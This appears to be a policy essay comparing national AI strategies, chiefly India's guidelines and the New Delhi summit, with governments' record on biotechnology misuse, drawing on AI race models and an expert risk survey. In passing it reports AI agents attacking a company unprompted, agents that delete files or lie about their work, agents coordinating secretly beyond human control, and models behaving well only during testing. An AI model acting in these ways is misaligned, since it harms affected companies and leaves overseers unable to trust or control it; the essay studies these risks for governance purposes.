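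The main policy now is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee wrote for the electronics and IT ministry, MeitY. The committee compared AI to nuclear energy and biotechnology as a dual-use technology, and made "innovation over restraint" one of its seven principles. It listed loss of control among six main kinds of risk. It also warned that AI agents might communicate secretly and work together in ways people can't control, eight months before hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

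To address loss of control, the committee recommended that people be able to review and override AI at critical points. It suggested automatic cut-offs where AI acts too fast for human review, as in share trading. These precautions are sensible for companies that use AI, but they don't require a developer to find out whether a model will misbehave.

The committee was less thorough on catastrophic misuse. Its list of risks gives deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as examples of malicious use and threats to national security. Although the committee compared AI with biotechnology, it didn't list biological weapons, the most obvious danger of combining the two.

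The committee also wanted India's risk framework to rest on "empirical evidence of harm", and proposed a national database of AI incidents to collect it. Such a database is a good way to learn about biased lending software, which may harm thousands of people before anyone corrects it, but it works badly for an engineered pandemic because the evidence would arrive too late. The committee partly addressed this problem by recommending exercises to anticipate future dangers.

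*Astra* (2026), a white paper that sorts AI risks in India into 37 classes, leaves out catastrophic risks as "speculative" given how Indians use AI today. That is reasonable for a tool meant to check software for schools and lenders, but a national risk framework needs a wider scope. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, gave parliament examples of AI's risks. Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* reported them as bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. The reported examples did not include loss of control, although it was in his own ministry's guidelines.

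On the four checks, India names alignment risk clearly and misuse only in part. It assigns technical work to the AI Safety Institute, but MeitY is responsible for both the adoption and the regulation of AI, a dual mandate like that of the Department of Biotechnology. The mission pays for some safety tools as well as chips. India fails the last check for both risks, because the guidelines are voluntary and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records no AI regulator and no legal powers specific to AI. The government did amend its binding internet rules in 2026 to make platforms label or remove synthetic content. That change addresses deepfakes, which, unlike misaligned models, had already hurt people in India.

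### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost for AI. Before the summit, Greg Butchello of NTI had warned that the combination of AI and biology wasn't getting the attention it needed there, and urged India to build in safeguards while its AI and biotechnology industries were still growing.

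The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has one short passage on security, in which the signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and welcomed voluntary measures by industry. They didn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, although the Bletchley declaration had covered misuse and alignment. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries backed the text and that it contained no concrete commitments.

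India chose the summit's themes, but it is not solely to blame for the result. Britain, China and the United States signed the same declaration, and a text that so many governments must accept tends to be vague. According to Aletihad (2026), Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". A stronger text might have lost the signature of the United States, where most frontier developers work.

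### Neglect or a sensible choice?

The best defence of importing states is that they have little influence over the most dangerous models and have many other uses for their money. African countries account for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. A health ministry that can't staff its clinics has good reason not to hire people to test models it can't change. Some governments are also a more immediate danger than any rogue model. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found credible evidence in 35 of 135 countries that the government itself had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks.

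Iluobe and Selvan reply that AI's harms aren't distant, because disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs have already reached Africa. This is a good answer to a government that ignores AI's harms altogether, but it does little to show that governments should worry more about catastrophe. It could even support strategies that concentrate on these existing harms.

Their argument about timing is stronger. Governments are now choosing suppliers and building AI into public services, and those choices will be hard to reverse. If an electricity company lets AI agents run its network and dismisses the engineers who could run it by hand, it will struggle to switch the agents off later.

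Importing states are also exposed to disasters that start elsewhere. NTI argues that weak health systems leave many of them especially vulnerable to a biological attack. This vulnerability makes precautions at home more valuable, though it gives governments no power over foreign developers.

An importing government can probably do more about misuse than about alignment. Alignment depends mostly on how the developer trains the model, so the importing state can control little beyond where and how people use it. With misuse, the attacker, the laboratory and the DNA supplier may all be inside the country. The model may be too, because small, specialised biological models, which NTI warns can be dangerous, need much less computing power than frontier models.

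Mauritania can therefore reasonably do without its own institute for testing frontier models, and doing so would not be neglect. Ignoring dual-use risk is harder to justify in India, which is paying companies to build large models, wants more synthetic biology start-ups, and already has DNA manufacturers that don't appear to screen their orders.

### What an importing state could do

A government that buys AI can put safety conditions in the contract. It could require the seller to share safety test results, report serious incidents in other countries, keep records of what AI agents do, and let officials suspend the system at any time. Much of this evidence should already exist because of the EU's AI Act. A large developer might refuse a small country's terms, but several neighbours could negotiate together. Contracts would help more with alignment than with misuse, because a criminal can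 use a private account or a model downloaded for free.

Research funders can also set conditions. Butchello points to the International Bio Funders Compact, whose members require the projects they fund to have adequate safeguards and help pay for those safeguards. This money matters in countries where a laboratory couldn't otherwise afford them. But these conditions, like American grant rules, don't cover privately funded companies.

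Screening DNA synthesis orders is probably the most useful measure against biological misuse, and NTI recommends it to Global South countries. It can stop a dangerous order whichever AI model helped the customer, so the government doesn't need to inspect AI models. A country without DNA manufacturers could require importers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and to check the final customer themselves. Someone would have to investigate suspicious orders and inspect the importers, but small countries could share that work. *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, proposes using existing Southeast Asian institutions to oversee AI and biosecurity and to train people across the region.

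Importing states could also contribute more to international rules. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Amharic or Yoruba, and local testers could more easily discover this. India, South Africa and the African Union belong to the G20, where Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact in 2027. All three could ask that developers report serious incidents to every country where people use the model, not only to the government of the country where they built it.

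## Does the biotechnology record carry over to AI?

Most governments left deliberate misuse out of their biotechnology plans, and few have made rules that would stop it. This record is a fairly good guide to how they will regulate catastrophic AI risk, since most still lack binding rules in both fields. It is a worse guide to their AI strategies, some of which discuss weapons risks that the biotechnology plans ignored. Biotechnology is also a better guide to misuse than to alignment, because an AI system might behave well only during testing, and biologists have never had to regulate a product like that.

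The argument for carrying the record over has four steps:

1. In biotechnology, growth ministries wrote the plans, states feared falling behind their rivals, and much of the harm from a disaster would have fallen abroad. These features led governments to neglect misuse.
2. AI policy has the same features.
3. AI doesn't differ from biotechnology in ways that would cancel their effect.
4. National AI strategies will therefore tend to give catastrophic risk too little weight.

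### What caused the neglect in biotechnology

The claim about causes is only partly right. A growth ministry's job helps explain why its plan omits misuse, but the explanations based on rivalry and foreign harm apply to only some of the six governments. The lack of laws has more to do with governments' habit of waiting for an accident or attack before making binding rules.

If promotion caused governments to neglect dual-use risk in biotechnology, the most ambitious AI plans should give the least attention to catastrophe. If governments instead respond to visible harm, their attention should depend on what AI systems have already done. The American case fits the second account better. The White House's 2025 AI plan was openly a plan to win a race, yet it was more specific about weapons than the 2012 bioeconomy plan. When models became good at finding software flaws, officials arranged voluntary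 tests of their hacking skill, but no equivalent tests of whether they could help with biological weapons.

### Ministries, rivals and foreign victims

Growth ministries are in charge of much AI policy, as they were of biotechnology. One difference is that the British and American ministries employ staff to study dangerous models. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, and its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. That makes the subject harder for the ministries to overlook, but it also means that the staff's superiors want the industry to grow.

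Rivalry is stronger in AI than in biotechnology. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, to intensify as they approach general AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if racing leads developers to replace each generation of models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use that generation for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

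AI disasters could also cross borders at least as easily as a pandemic. The country that hosts a developer gains tax revenue and prestige, while an escaped AI agent or an AI-designed pathogen could hurt people anywhere. All the features in the second step are therefore present in AI, and rivalry is more intense than it was in biotechnology. Several researchers have used mathematical models to study how rivalry affects safeguards.

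### A race between two countries

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

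A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two countries know each other's capability, enmity is 0.8, and the leader is 0.4 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other country can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. Should it do so?

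- If it holds back, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success, which is worth 0.2 to the other country. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
- If it overtakes, it has almost a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. The expected value is almost 0.2.

The other country therefore overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.5. Holding back is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the other country. Overtaking would be worth less than 0.1, because it would mean a safety level below 0.1. The other country holds back, and the leader wins with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

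In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety level (enmity 0.8) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.8) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

A larger lead and better relations between rivals thus both weaken the incentive to cut safeguards. This partly supports the American argument that leadership helps safety, but only if the lead is large and the leader uses it to be careful. A government with a narrow lead that regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe has the strongest reason to cut safeguards.

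In a version of the model where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams also increases the danger. If enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. In this respect, it helps that only a few companies can build the most advanced AI.

It is less clear whether racers should know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found the danger lowest when no racer knew any capability, even its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compared races in which states know only their own capability with races in which every state's capability is public. Making capabilities public usually reduced the risk, except where a small lead almost guaranteed victory. Rules that require AI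 developers to disclose what their models can do could therefore make some races safer and others more dangerous.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A later model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), drops both assumptions. Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

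Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger of each deployment but also makes deployment more attractive. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states can hold back while one is ahead if the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster per deployment. If that chance falls below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Researchers who reduced the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall risk, though further improvements would eventually bring it down again.

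This could easily happen with alignment, where a partial fix might persuade developers to give AI agents access to systems they would previously have kept closed. That suggests governments can't rely on safety research alone and also need some say over deployment, though it isn't an argument against the research.

Stafford and colleagues also qualify the lesson of the two-country example. If enmity is high and the trailing state is nearly as capable as the leader, it may gamble on a dangerous deployment, so a modest lead can be more dangerous than a tie.

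### Where AI differs from biotechnology

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, while many laboratories can order synthetic DNA. A regulator should find the AI companies easier to inspect, although each has far more political influence than a typical DNA supplier. This advantage also shrinks when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because people can then run it without the company's knowledge.

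Many life scientists have never heard of dual-use research, but governments have little excuse for not knowing about AI's risks, because AI companies warn the public about their own products and several publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. Warnings from inside a field don't always lead to restraint, however. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) shows this by comparing AI with genetic engineering. In the 1970s, leading geneticists called for a pause in certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and university and industry laboratories all observed it. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions, which soon appeared in American guidelines. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but developers ignored it, including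 many who had signed it.

Vermeer attributes the earlier success to a fairly small community that agreed on the risks and kept to technical safety questions. AI developers do not agree on the risks, and they have much more money at stake than the geneticists did in 1975.

AI also progresses faster than biotechnology. The White House took 18 months to revise its rules on DNA screening. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) bases its model of competition on a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field in the same amount of time. The scenario may be too fast, but even at half that speed, a government that waited for a disaster before hiring experts would be too late. Rapid progress does help in one way, because smaller incidents also come sooner. Since governments tend to regulate harm they have seen, they may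 get more warnings from AI than they did from biotechnology.

Biotechnology also has a treaty that AI lacks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections and didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it did establish that no government may openly seek a biological weapon. Governments openly seek military AI, and Stafford and colleagues list cyberwarfare, autonomous drones and intelligence analysis among the uses over which states are already competing. A ministry that wants models to find flaws in an enemy's software can't easily treat that ability as illegitimate when a company builds it.

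A treaty would also be hard to enforce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many stress that inspectors would struggle to verify what software can do, so some propose monitoring the advanced chips that developers need. Chips are at least physical objects, like pathogens and DNA. Governments have also tried to control software itself. According to Vermeer's history of encryption, American export controls slowed the spread of encryption software, but determined users got it anyway.

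Military demand could help alignment a little, because commanders don't want weapons that ignore orders. It could also make governments less willing to accept outside inspection or any limit on speed.

These differences don't cancel the pressures that AI shares with biotechnology. Concentration and early warnings make neglect of dual-use risk easier to correct, but speed and military demand make that neglect more dangerous.

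### Who has a reason to prevent misuse and misalignment

A misaligned system harms its own developer. An agent that deletes files or lies about its work is a poor product, and one that attacks another company can land its developer in court, as happened to OpenAI. A developer loses less when a customer uses an obedient model to hurt strangers. On this reasoning, governments should concentrate on misuse and leave alignment mostly to the companies.

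The commercial motive to fix faults works best when customers notice them. A rare failure that never appears in testing won't cost a company any sales until it happens, and the company then pays for only part of the damage. In Gan's model, three AI labs compete for a prize, and a catastrophe would destroy what all three hope to gain. Each lab wants to arrive first, and it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates because it ignores the other two labs' losses. A lab in this race accepts another month's delay only if that reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.75 points if there were no race.

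In Gan's model, labs that race finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may use to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. But the model shows how companies that would all be ruined by misalignment could still choose to race towards it.

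*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that if a catastrophe would hit every racer equally, its size doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting. A developer who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system anyway can't escape the danger by holding back. This conclusion depends on the rival being unstoppable. If restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

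People also take such risks in experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move paid more immediately. Each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Many players chose the unsafe move even when the maximum was 90 per cent, about as often as when it was 60 per cent.

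Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind generally chose it more often than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after the data had failed to support their original predictions, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Volunteers in a game may also behave differently from executives, who have boards and lawyers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that private risk will make racers careful.

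Governments are better equipped to deal with misuse than with alignment. Police and intelligence agencies already pursue terrorists and hackers, and laws against weapons apply whatever tools an attacker uses. Testers can also check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. No established security agency works on alignment, only a few young institutes, and there is no agreed test for whether a model that behaves well in an evaluation will keep doing so afterwards.

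In biotechnology, the closest equivalent to an alignment failure is a laboratory accident. Nobody intends the harm, it begins inside the organisation doing the work, and the staff may be the first victims. Governments dealt with laboratory accidents better than with misuse, so if the biotechnology record carried over directly to AI, they would also deal with alignment better than with misuse. American AI policy has instead dealt better with misuse, probably because governments in both fields began with the harm they could see. In biology the accidents came first, whereas criminals were using AI for fraud and hacking well before an AI agent attacked a company unprompted.

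Biosafety offers one precedent for alignment. *Catching Bugs*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, examines the American programme that requires laboratories to register before they hold listed pathogens. It suggests the programme as a model for licensing AI during development, before a product reaches the market. Such licensing would have been relevant to the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Catching Bugs* also warns against regulating by checklist. An inspector can check a laboratory's air filters against a standard, but a developer could complete every item on a list and still not know what its model will do.

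### How specialists rank the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds from September to November 2025, in which the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. They made one estimate assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and another assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures.

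| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

The experts therefore put misuse somewhat above misalignment, as governments do. But the gap is small, and "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from both. In the large sample of American federal documents, about three times as many mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm as mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Document counts and probability estimates measure different things, but it is hard to justify giving misuse so much more attention when the experts rate its risk only slightly higher. The survey ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the experts might rate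 misalignment higher now.

The order of the risks is more reliable than the percentages. Even with practical measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and they gave environmental harm and weapons the same 12 per cent. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each person rated only risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, though at least one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths. The survey's definition of catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion, which would be terrible but far less severe than the end of civilisation.

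The surveyed experts also rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, since those who could prevent the harm wouldn't suffer the worst of it. They doubt that self-regulation will be enough, and cite a 2026 report that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

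In aviation and medicine, too, the people at risk are not the people responsible, yet both fields are fairly safe because governments impose standards and courts award damages. This separation is therefore a reason to expect too little safety without regulation, but not to expect regulation to fail.

### Objections to the comparison

Six governments make a small sample, and they aren't independent of one another. Singapore's officials studied American and British law before writing their own. Hatz describes a similar problem with the nuclear analogy, because there was only one nuclear history and nobody can rerun it under different policies. We can't use a sample like this to estimate what share of AI strategies will neglect catastrophe, but we can check whether a supposed cause was present where neglect occurred and absent where it didn't. Dual mandates look like a weak explanation by that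 test. Hatz adds that a comparison can be a useful warning even when the two technologies differ greatly.

Critics could also say that anyone looking for neglect will choose a technology where it is easy to find. Someone who started from the history of nuclear weapons might expect governments to control dangerous AI quite well. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But nuclear weapons began as secret state projects and had destroyed two cities before governments negotiated any controls. AI, like much of biotechnology, has developed mainly in private companies, and most governments have treated it chiefly as a source of growth. The biotechnology cases weren't all failures either, since Singapore and China passed strict laboratory laws.

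Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, but this is only weak evidence that governments judged the danger correctly. Scientists first made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. If the chance of an engineered pandemic had been 1 per cent in each of the 24 years since then, the chance of seeing none would still have been 79 per cent. With a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent, it would have been 95 per cent. The lack of a pandemic is therefore evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it can't distinguish between 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The biotechnology record shows that governments left gaps in their rules, but it doesn't show that those gaps led to mass deaths.

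Finally, safety may hardly conflict with growth. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments can hire experts, gather information and prepare legal powers now, with a negligible effect on innovation. They oppose strict rules on AI development at this stage. If they are right about the effect on innovation, a growth ministry has no good reason to resist these preparations, and promoting AI need not lead governments to neglect its risks.

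They are probably right about many measures, including reporting duties and better-staffed institutes. But Congress still hasn't required DNA screening, which is also cheap and has support from leading manufacturers and both American parties. Low cost removes one reason for neglect, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act. Some of the measures that might matter most are also expensive. According to Gan, the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, while the common rule that slows all the labs down reduces it to 4 per cent. A growth ministry can accept audits without giving up much growth, but a speed limit would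 conflict directly with its targets.
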